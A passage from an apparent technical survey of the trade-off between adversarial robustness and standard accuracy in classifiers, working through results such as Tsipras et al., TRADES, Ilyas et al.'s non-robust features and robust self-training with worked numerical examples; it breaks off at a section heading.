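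In linear regression, p is both the number of parameters and the dimension of the input, so changing the size of the model also changes the problem. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the two. It keeps the linear relation between inputs and labels but fits it with N random features. Each feature takes a random projection of the input, sets negative values to zero, and then subtracts a constant. Training adjusts only the weights on these features, so the number of trained parameters, N, can grow while the inputs stay the same.

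In high dimensions, the attack again has a nearly closed form. It changes the error by about ε times the slope of the fitted function at the attacked input, and this slope is almost the same at nearly every input. In linear regression the slope is the length of the weight vector, so this is the same penalty applied to a curved function.

When ε is close to zero, the risk peaks at N = n and then falls, reaching its lowest value with infinitely many features. When the same positive radius is used for training and evaluation, the robust risk peaks at N > n, and the peak moves to larger N as ε increases. The best number of features can also be finite. With three examples per input dimension and no label noise, for example, the robust risk for radii up to 0.5 is lowest at some finite N above n and then rises again. With many more examples per dimension, the best model can have fewer features than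 there are examples.

At radii of 1 or more, Hassani and Javanmard find that the trained model has a higher robust risk than the zero predictor at every number of features they plot. With unlimited data, training could not have done worse than the zero predictor, because it could have set all the weights to zero. The excess must therefore come from choosing the weights on a finite training set, as in the linear example where training at 0.5 gave a robust risk of 2.31. They don't divide the robust risk into adversarial bias and adversarial variance, so it is unclear how much of the excess averaging many trained models would remove.

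Hassani and Javanmard argue that this result does not contradict proofs that large models are necessary to fit data both exactly and smoothly, because a robust model need not fit its training data exactly. If the labels contain noise, a smaller model with a gentler slope can be the better choice.

### Classification depends on direction

Much of this account relies on the size of the predictions, which matters less in classification. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, again with n and the dimension growing in proportion. Their formula for the error rate on clean inputs is

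$$E=\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)\,q}}\right)$$

where M measures the overlap between the fitted weights and the true ones, q and ρ are their squared lengths (all three weighted by the variances of the inputs), and τ is the label noise. Multiplying the fitted weights by a constant changes M and √q by the same factor, so the error rate stays the same. Without label noise, weights at a cosine of 0.9 to the true ones misclassify 14% of inputs, whatever their length.

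The unlimited-data solution cθ₀ loses accuracy as a regression model when c falls, but as a classifier it would make the same decisions at every c above zero. Shrinkage alone therefore can't reproduce the accuracy loss of image classifiers, though it would still raise their squared loss by making the probabilities less extreme. Adversarial training can change the decisions only if it changes the direction of the weight vector.

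Tanner and colleagues make this possible by dividing the inputs into blocks of features. Features in different blocks can differ in variance, how much they matter for the label, and how far the attacker can move them. The perturbations used in training can also differ in shape from those used at test time. When all features are in one block and data are plentiful, every form of adversarial training performs equally well.

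A short calculation suggests why. Suppose block j has input variance ψⱼ, and let Δⱼ be larger the further the training attack may move the features in that block. With unlimited data, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that training multiplies the true weights in block j by a number proportional to

$$\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_j+g\,\Delta_j}$$

where g is the same for all blocks and grows out of the strength of the attack. With a single block, all the weights shrink by the same factor and their direction is unchanged. With two blocks of equal variance, g = 1, and Δ equal to 0 in one block and 1 in the other, the attack halves the weights in the second block relative to those in the first. If both blocks matter equally for the label, the cosine between the new weights and the true ones is about 0.95, and the error rate without label noise rises from zero to about 10%.

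If the features in the second block have almost no influence on the label, halving their weights barely reduces accuracy. Tanner and colleagues likewise find that training can defend against attacks in some directions without sacrificing accuracy, while defending against attacks in others creates a trade-off. They also find that protecting all features uniformly is an effective defence. In classification, the size of the trade-off therefore depends on whether the easily attacked features also predict the label.

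Having many parameters also harms some classifiers less than the regression results suggest. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) considers two well-separated classes, with a small share of the training labels wrong and an input dimension far larger than the sample size n, at least of the order of n² log n. It proves that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still come close to the lowest possible standard and robust risk. The radius must be smaller than the margin of the training data, and the distance between the classes must grow with the dimension. With so many dimensions, the classifier can fit each wrong label using directions that hardly affect its decisions on new inputs. This doesn't contradict the results of Hassani and Javanmard, whose random-feature models use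 a squared loss and a fixed number of examples per input dimension.

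## Predictive features that an attacker can reverse

In linear regression with unlimited data, the most accurate and the most robust weights differ because smaller weights weaken the attack. Shrinking all the weights equally does not change a linear classifier's decisions, so a conflict between accuracy and robustness in classification must have another cause. One possible cause is that a small perturbation can easily reverse some features that predict the label well. A robust classifier has to stop relying on these features, and it loses any information that only they provide.

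### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this idea with a small model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

If η = 2/√d and d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of ±0.02, and its sign matches the label 50.8% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(2), or 97.7%, which makes it a better predictor than the strong feature.

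An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, here 0.04, can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature. This changes each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, so their average predicts the label correctly only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.04 can't flip its sign, and it still predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every classifier, linear or not. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η or more,

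$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy.

An attacker can shift every weak feature by −2ηy and leave x₁ alone. The weak features of an attacked input with label −1 then have exactly the same distribution as those of a clean input with label +1. Only x₁ can help tell the two apart, and it is sometimes wrong. An output of −1 is correct for the attacked negative but wrong for a clean positive with the same features. For either value of x₁, these clean positives are at least (1 − p)/p times as common as the attacked negatives. Each percentage point of robust accuracy on negatives therefore adds at least 1/19 of a point of standard error on positives. The same holds with the labels swapped, and averaging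 over both gives the bound.

The argument doesn't involve a training set, so the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ reaches the limit exactly, with 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

The model also shows how standard accuracy changes with the training radius ε. With unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest robust error at radius ε treats each weak feature as if its mean were η − ε, the lowest value to which the attacker can push it. For η = 2/√d and large d, this gives the following accuracies, which the paper does not list:

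| Training radius ε | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at evaluation radius 2η | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| η/2 | 98.5% | 28.4% | 28.9% |
| 3η/4 | 95.9% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| η | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Most of the loss in standard accuracy occurs as ε rises from η/2 to η. Above η the classifier ignores the weak features, so standard accuracy stays at 95% until ε reaches 1, when the attacker can also cancel x₁. If the features had many different strengths, the classifier would drop them one by one as ε grew, and accuracy would fall more gradually.

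Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training does not find the robust solution. They consider a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises a margin-based loss, when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d). Trained on unlimited clean data, it has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy at radius 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs.

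They looked for the same behaviour in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training without the weakly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they put pixels back, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence that the mechanism works outside the artificial model, though only for a linear classifier on an easy task.

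### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of a classifier into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the standard risk, measured by misclassifications. The boundary error is Javanmard and Mehrabi's boundary risk, here the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

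"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example of the conflict with a single feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into stripes of width ε, labeled −1 and +1 in turn. The most accurate classifier predicts the label of each stripe and has no natural error. But every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can change every prediction, and the boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has no decision boundary, so no attack can change its answer. It gets half of the inputs wrong with or without an attack, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

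The labels in the stripes example contain no noise, whereas in linear regression the conflict between accuracy and robustness at small radii required noise as well as an attack. The stripes produce a conflict because the attacker can turn an input into a genuine member of the other class. Researchers disagree about whether image classes lie close enough together for an attacker to do this.

The split suggests training on both errors at once. Neither error is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with a smooth loss φ, such as the logistic loss. Their method, TRADES, minimises

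$$\mathbb E\Big\{\varphi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

where f(X) is a score whose sign gives the predicted class. If the attacker can flip the sign of the score, the product f(X)f(X′) is negative and φ is at least 1. The second term is therefore never smaller than the boundary error.

For networks with several classes, the usual form of TRADES puts a weight β, which plays the role of 1/λ, in front of the second term:

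$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Standard adversarial training compares the attacked prediction with the label, whereas the second term of the TRADES loss, weighted by β, compares it with the clean prediction. This term penalises any change in the prediction, even if the clean prediction was wrong. In the stripe example, a β near zero leads to the accurate classifier and a very large β leads to the constant one. Changing β therefore moves the classifier along the trade-off without changing the training radius.

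Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the attacked copy. Its TRADES loss is 0.11 + 0.23β. A less confident network that gives the correct class 0.6 on both images has a loss of 0.51 for every β. The more confident network has the lower loss when β = 1 (0.33) but the higher loss when β = 6 (1.46). A larger β can therefore raise bias on clean images by lowering confidence as well as by changing decisions.

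Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 57%, in a setting where a set of earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. But their method could work well even if some classifier were both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at the population level, so its success is not evidence for the conflict in the stripe example.

### Separating robust and non-robust features in images

The models above contain reversible features because their designers put them there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether image datasets contain them too. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if

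$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

for some ρ > 0, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

for some γ > 0, where the attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for each image. A useful feature that does not pass the second test is a non-robust feature. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an attack of size ε lowers the correlation of a weak feature from about η to η − ε, so the feature is non-robust once ε reaches η. The correlation of the strong feature falls only from 0.9 to 0.9 − ε.

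Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. In one experiment they tried to keep only robust features. For every training image x, they started from another image, chosen at random, and changed its pixels until its representation in an adversarially trained network (the values in the last layer before the output) was almost the same as that of x. They gave the new image the label of x. Any feature that this network ignored still came from the random starting image, so it had no connection with the label.

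A network trained on these new images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images, although somewhat lower than the robust network used to make them. When Ilyas and colleagues made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training procedure.

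In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features were useful. They chose a target class for every training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and changed the label to match. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture that still shows a cat may be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

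| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad categories such as dogs, birds and fish. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. With random targets, the visible content of an image has almost no relation to its new label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

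Fixed targets make a harder test. If every cat in the training set is labeled "dog", a network that learns from visible content will call every cat in the test set a dog. If all the classes are changed in this way, it will score 0%. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the perturbations often outweighed the visible content, even though that content predicted the training labels perfectly.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images. This supports the idea that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features.

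### Objections to the feature account

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, so a network trained on them learns nothing that helps on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say their results do not rule out other causes of vulnerability. But they maintain that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

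Bias and variance do not easily distinguish bugs from features, because each retrained copy faces an attack made for it and will make mistakes either way. Transfer between networks is a better test. Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful, which suggests that attacks that do transfer are more likely to use real features.

Gabriel Goh raised the possibility of leakage, in which the perturbation towards the target class also slightly changes robust features and the new network learns from those. He found that leakage could explain a small amount of accuracy with random targets. It cannot explain the result with fixed targets, where the robust features as a whole point to the wrong class.

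Goh also found a gap in the definition. Suppose one feature is robust and useful, and another is useless but easy to change. Their sum is correlated with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the useless part. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though all its information about the label comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the gap but say their experiments exclude this case, because networks trained on the perturbed images could not have classified normal images if the perturbations had changed only useless features.

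Other critics question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. To explain the accuracy loss, the features only need to help predict the label, which is a weaker requirement. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns that mean nothing to people. If so, adversarial training would discard fine detail from the objects people look at.

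The experiments show that non-robust features predict the label, but not that they contain information missing from the robust ones, which is the most important gap for the trade-off. If the robust features were sufficient, dropping the non-robust ones would not reduce population accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of this, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary and adversarial training finds one with perfect accuracy and robustness. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak features correct the strong feature's errors, which occur on 5% of inputs.

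Tsipras and colleagues argue indirectly that non-robust features in real data improve accuracy. People are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. This is only suggestive, since networks may have other advantages.

### When the best classifiers differ

Gaussian classes make it possible to say exactly when dropping or down-weighting features costs accuracy. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, compare the most accurate and the most robust classifier for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. For equally common classes, the most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the most robust weights are

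$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-\varepsilon z^*)$$

where z* has entries between −1 and 1 and brings the two classes as close together as the attack allows. The robust classifier is thus the ordinary best classifier for the classes after the attack. If the features are independent, every mean moves towards zero by ε, and a feature whose mean is smaller than ε gets no weight.

For an ℓ2 attack, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses a similar formula already known from earlier work:

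$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

The term τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack radius. Each independent feature gets the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where λᵢ is its variance, so an attack changes the weights as if it added variance τ to every feature. Features with little variance of their own lose the largest share of their weight, because τ is large compared with λᵢ.

Take two independent features, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. By itself, the first predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time and the second 97.7%. The more reliable feature is also the easier one to reverse, because its mean is so small. The formulas give these standard accuracies for the most robust classifier:

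| Radius | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 91.8% |

A radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At 0.2, the ℓ∞ attack can cancel the reliable feature completely, so the classifier has to rely on the other feature.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for small radii, the accuracy gap is at most proportional to ε², with a constant that depends on μ and Σ. The gap shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. They conclude that robust classifiers with almost perfect accuracy should be possible in theory, although practical algorithms rarely achieve this. If so, much of the measured accuracy loss would need another explanation. But the conclusion depends on which radii count as small. In the example above, 0.1 is small and 0.2 is not, and nobody knows the corresponding scale for the features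 of a photograph.

They also give the exact condition for having no gap. With independent features and an ℓ∞ attack, all the non-zero means must have the same size, at least ε. The variances may differ, because moving every mean towards zero by the same amount then shrinks all the weights by the same factor. For an ℓ2 attack, the means may differ, but the variances must be equal in all the directions that separate the classes. The same data can therefore have a gap under one norm and none under the other. This agrees with the logistic model, where features of equal variance led to a loss of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks.

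Unequal class sizes can create an accuracy gap even when there is none with balanced classes. The robust classifier shrinks its weights but not its constant term, which favours the more common class, so the constant has more influence on the decision. Suppose all the means are equal, ε is three quarters of each mean, and the best classifier for balanced classes has an error rate of 2.3%. The robust classifier has the same error rate when the classes are balanced. If 80% of inputs belong to one class, the error rate is 1.7% for the most accurate classifier and 5.4% for the robust one.

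Kumano extends the ℓ2 result to linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. They learn in context, inferring a new task from labelled examples in their input without changing their parameters. Every task has the same two Gaussian classes, randomly rotated. The labelled examples are clean, and an attacker perturbs only the input that the transformer has to classify.

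Whether robustness and accuracy conflict depends on r, the number of distinct variances among the directions that separate the two classes. Kumano assumes that the attack radius is smaller than the length of μ and that the transformer has at least r layers. If r is 1, adversarial training does not increase the standard error. If r is 2 or more, adversarial training at any positive radius leaves the standard error above the minimum by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many training tasks and examples per task.

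The proof uses the formula for w. The robust weights are parallel to the most accurate ones only if λ/(λ + τ) is the same for every variance λ that matters, which is impossible when τ is positive and two of those variances differ. Under the same condition, ordinary training never reaches the lowest robust error, however much data it has. Adding layers does not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict comes from the data and not from what the transformer can represent.

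Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on real images, using pairs of classes that did not appear in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but individual runs varied by nearly four points, so this drop is uncertain. Because these networks had limited data, the theorem's condition may not be the cause of either drop.

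### Consequences for bias and variance

With unlimited data, all the lost accuracy is bias, as in linear regression, so more data from the same distribution cannot remove it. Adding a feature that is both robust and informative would reduce the loss, as would limiting the attack so that it cannot change the useful features.

This agrees with most of what Yu and colleagues measured, a bias that rises steadily with the training radius. A steady rise would require features of many strengths, because in the model with identical weak features, most of the accuracy loss occurs over a narrow range of radii.

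The account does not by itself predict a peak in variance. It describes which features the best classifier uses, while variance depends on how precisely a limited training set determines their weights. Giving up thousands of weak features should, if anything, lower variance, because training has fewer weights to estimate. The account also does not link variance to the point where a network stops fitting its attacked training images. Yu and colleagues simulated bias and variance on this model, but with weak features that added little accuracy. The peak in image networks therefore needs another cause, even if lost features explain the rise in bias.

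Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with and without ℓ2 attacks on increasingly large parts of three image datasets. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the training sets grew, this benefit disappeared, and the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. A population-level conflict would produce this pattern, because limited data can hide the accuracy lost by giving up predictive features while regularisation still helps. But the curves end at the full size of each dataset, so they don't show whether the gap would remain or close with far more images.

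## When the accuracy loss comes from too little data

Standard accuracy can also fall even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict at the population level. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which a single predictor is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In these problems, training on perturbed examples with correct labels can still raise the error on clean inputs, because the training set is too small to identify that predictor. The learned predictor is therefore a guess, which the extra examples can make worse.

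The perturbations in these problems are consistent, meaning that they never change the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that small changes to photographs are also consistent, because people do not notice them. If so, human vision shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible, at least up to the accuracy of a person. It does not show that a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best network, because people make more mistakes than trained networks on some benchmarks.

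### A staircase fitted with a smooth curve

In their main example, the input is a number t and the correct label is t rounded down, so a graph of the labels looks like a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly above a whole number, say by 0.5. An attacker can move an input from 4 to 4.5 or back, for instance, which leaves its label at 4.

The fitted model is the smoothest curve through the training points, the one with the smallest value of

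$$\int f''(t)^2\,dt$$

Beyond the last training point this curve continues as a straight line, because any further bend would add to the integral.

In a simple example, the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The line f(t) = t passes through all five points without bending, so ordinary training picks it. The line is wrong by 0.5 on the rare inputs between whole numbers, but exactly right at the unseen inputs 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

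Now add some perturbed points with their correct labels. If the curve has to pass through 4 at t = 4 and again at t = 4.5, it must turn over between them, and it leaves the training data heading slightly downwards. Solving for the smoothest curve gives these results:

| Perturbed points added | Slope beyond the last point | Prediction at t = 9 (correct value 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 2.57 | 16.9 |
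| 4.5 | −0.18 | 3.2 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 | −0.73 | 0.7 |
| Every point on each of the five steps | 0 | 4 |

Every added label is correct, but the fitted curve in every row after the first predicts the unseen steps badly. The last row is closest to adversarial training, which has to fit a whole neighbourhood of each example. Raghunathan and colleagues also find that perturbed points near the edge of the training data do the most harm, because they change the direction in which the curve continues.

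The harm can be arbitrarily large. In a version of the staircase with s steps, half of them rare, and a training set that grows in proportion to s, the error after augmentation provably exceeds the ordinary error by a factor that grows at least as fast as s², while the ordinary error goes to zero. But if the training set covers every step, the model learns the staircase by fitting the perturbed points. In simulations with between 22 and 1,000 training examples, the gap between the two errors shrank as the training set grew.

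### When correct extra points hurt a regression

The staircase is a special case of linear regression with more weights than examples. The labels are y = x·θ\*, without noise, and training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, weights θ have the standard error

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

An example with three weights shows how adding a correctly labelled input can make a weight less accurate. Let the first two true weights be 1 and 0, and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1). Ordinary training gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero, so only the first is wrong. Then add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1. The shortest solution now sets the first two weights to 0.5 each. This halves the error in the first weight but makes the second, which was right, wrong by 0.5.

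The extra point lowers the standard error only if the second input coordinate's variance is less than three times the first's. If both variances are 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the first is 1 and the second is 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

For the general result, let v be the part of the true weights that fitting the extra points recovers, and w the part that is still missing afterwards. Ordinary training misses v + w and augmented training misses only w, so

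$$L_{\text{ordinary}}-L_{\text{augmented}}=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The term vᵀΣv is the gain from fitting more points and is never negative. The other term can be negative, and augmentation hurts when it outweighs the gain. This other term is zero if the inputs vary equally in every direction, because v and w are perpendicular. The earlier linear-regression calculation used such inputs, so it could not show this effect. Correctly labeled extra points are also harmless if the combined data determine every weight, or if there is only one extra point and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ.

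In the staircase problem, the high-variance directions are broad trends across the whole range of t, and the low-variance directions are small local wiggles. Augmentation improves the fit to the wiggles but worsens the fit to the trend. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that error can increase by a large amount only if the true weights have a considerably larger norm than the ordinary solution. The true function must therefore be more complicated than the one ordinary training finds, as a staircase is more complicated than a line.

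All of this assumes models that fit their training data exactly, including the perturbed points. The result can therefore help explain lost accuracy below the robust interpolation threshold, where a network still fits its perturbed images, but not beyond it, where variance falls.

### The same error as bias or as variance

Raghunathan and colleagues call the error in the staircase problem "bias", which is correct when the training inputs are held fixed. There is no label noise, so the inputs determine the fitted curve. Repeating the training would give the same curve every time, so the variance is zero. Split-and-retrain, however, gives each network different training images, so part of the same error counts as variance.

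Suppose two training sets are equally likely, one reaching step 4 and the other step 6, and each model fits every point on its steps. Both curves stay flat beyond the data, so at t = 9, where the true value is 9, the models predict 4 and 6. Their squared errors are 25 and 9, which average 17. If the training inputs are held fixed, the variance is zero and all 17 is squared bias. If we instead average over the two training sets, the mean prediction is 5, so the squared bias is 16 and the variance is 1.

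Even under the second method, bias can make up most of the error caused by too little data, because different small samples can lead to similar mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that bias was the larger term in networks trained on 25,000 images. This finding is consistent with both a population-level conflict and a shortage of data. The two explanations differ in how the extra bias changes as the training set grows.

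Raghunathan and colleagues do not calculate how variance changes with the training radius. A rise in variance below the interpolation threshold seems plausible, because perturbed points near the edge of one sample bend the curve differently from those near the edge of another. But their results do not imply a peak.

### Robust self-training

In these examples, ordinary training gives a good overall shape and training on perturbed points gives robustness. Robust self-training combines the two with the help of unlabelled inputs:

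1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

Three papers from 2019, one of them by some of the same researchers, introduced the method to improve robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues show why it should protect standard accuracy too. In noiseless regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the new weights must fit all the labelled and perturbed points. Among the weights that do, the method picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. An error in a high-variance direction would change many of those predictions, so the method avoids such errors.

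In the three-weight example with variances 1 and 10, robust self-training sets the first two weights to 10/11 and 1/11 instead of 0.5 each. The standard error is then 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.75 for plain augmentation. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in this setting robust self-training never has a higher standard error than ordinary training, and that its robust error equals its standard error.

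They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from a collection called Tiny Images. These are the accuracies for WideResNet-28-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
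| Robust self-training, adversarial loss | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without unlabelled images, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. With them, robust self-training with the adversarial loss has standard accuracy 4.6 points lower than ordinary self-training, a fair comparison because both use the same images. The additional images therefore close a good part of the gap.

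Some of that improvement may come from including clean images in training, which could by itself raise clean accuracy. Robust self-training gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss, while the figures in the adversarial row come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained on attacked images only.

The predicted labels also matter. A related method uses the unlabelled images only to penalise predictions that change under attack. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy of 83.2% was lower than that of plain adversarial training.

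At smaller radii, robust self-training eliminated the loss of accuracy. With a smaller network and a radius of 2/255, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%, while robust self-training raised it to 95.2%. Robust self-training also increased robust accuracy from 77.9% to 83.5%. Raghunathan and colleagues do not report ordinary self-training for this network, so part of the gain over 94.6% may come from having more images.

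Training on some perturbations did not lower standard accuracy. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of changing pixel values, training on the worst of ten random changes raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%. This agrees with the regression result, where the effect of correctly labelled points depends on their direction.

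### How many examples robust accuracy requires

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a classifier needs to be robust with how many it needs to be accurate. In its Gaussian model, the two classes have means θ\* and −θ\* and standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The length of θ\* is √d, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

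A natural classifier multiplies each training input by its label, ±1, and uses the average of the results as its weights. With n examples, each weight is the true mean plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n. The noise has random signs, so much of it cancels on a clean input. An ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of it, because an attack of size ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

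Let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ\* be 1 or −1. The score for the correct class averages about 10,000 for any number of training examples. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and their average size is about 4.1. The classifier labels more than 99.9% of clean inputs correctly, but an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200, so robust accuracy is only around 50%. With four examples, the average size of the weights falls to about 2.2, the attack lowers the score by about 5,400, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

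The difference grows with the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when σ is small enough, a single example suffices for 99% standard accuracy. Robust accuracy of 99% needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples, for ε up to 1/4 and not too close to zero. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), they also prove a lower limit that applies to every learning method. With fewer than a constant times

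$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error of ½, so no method can do noticeably better than that.

The theorem explains low robust accuracy, but not a loss of standard accuracy. It shows only that a training set can be large enough for standard accuracy and still far too small for robust accuracy. The proof does not imply that adversarial training must make clean predictions worse, and in the worked example the same weights become both accurate and robust once there are enough examples.

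The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. If every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any ℓ∞ attack smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example is then enough for robustness as well as for ordinary accuracy, while linear classifiers without the rounding still need many more for robustness. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

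### When more data make clean predictions worse

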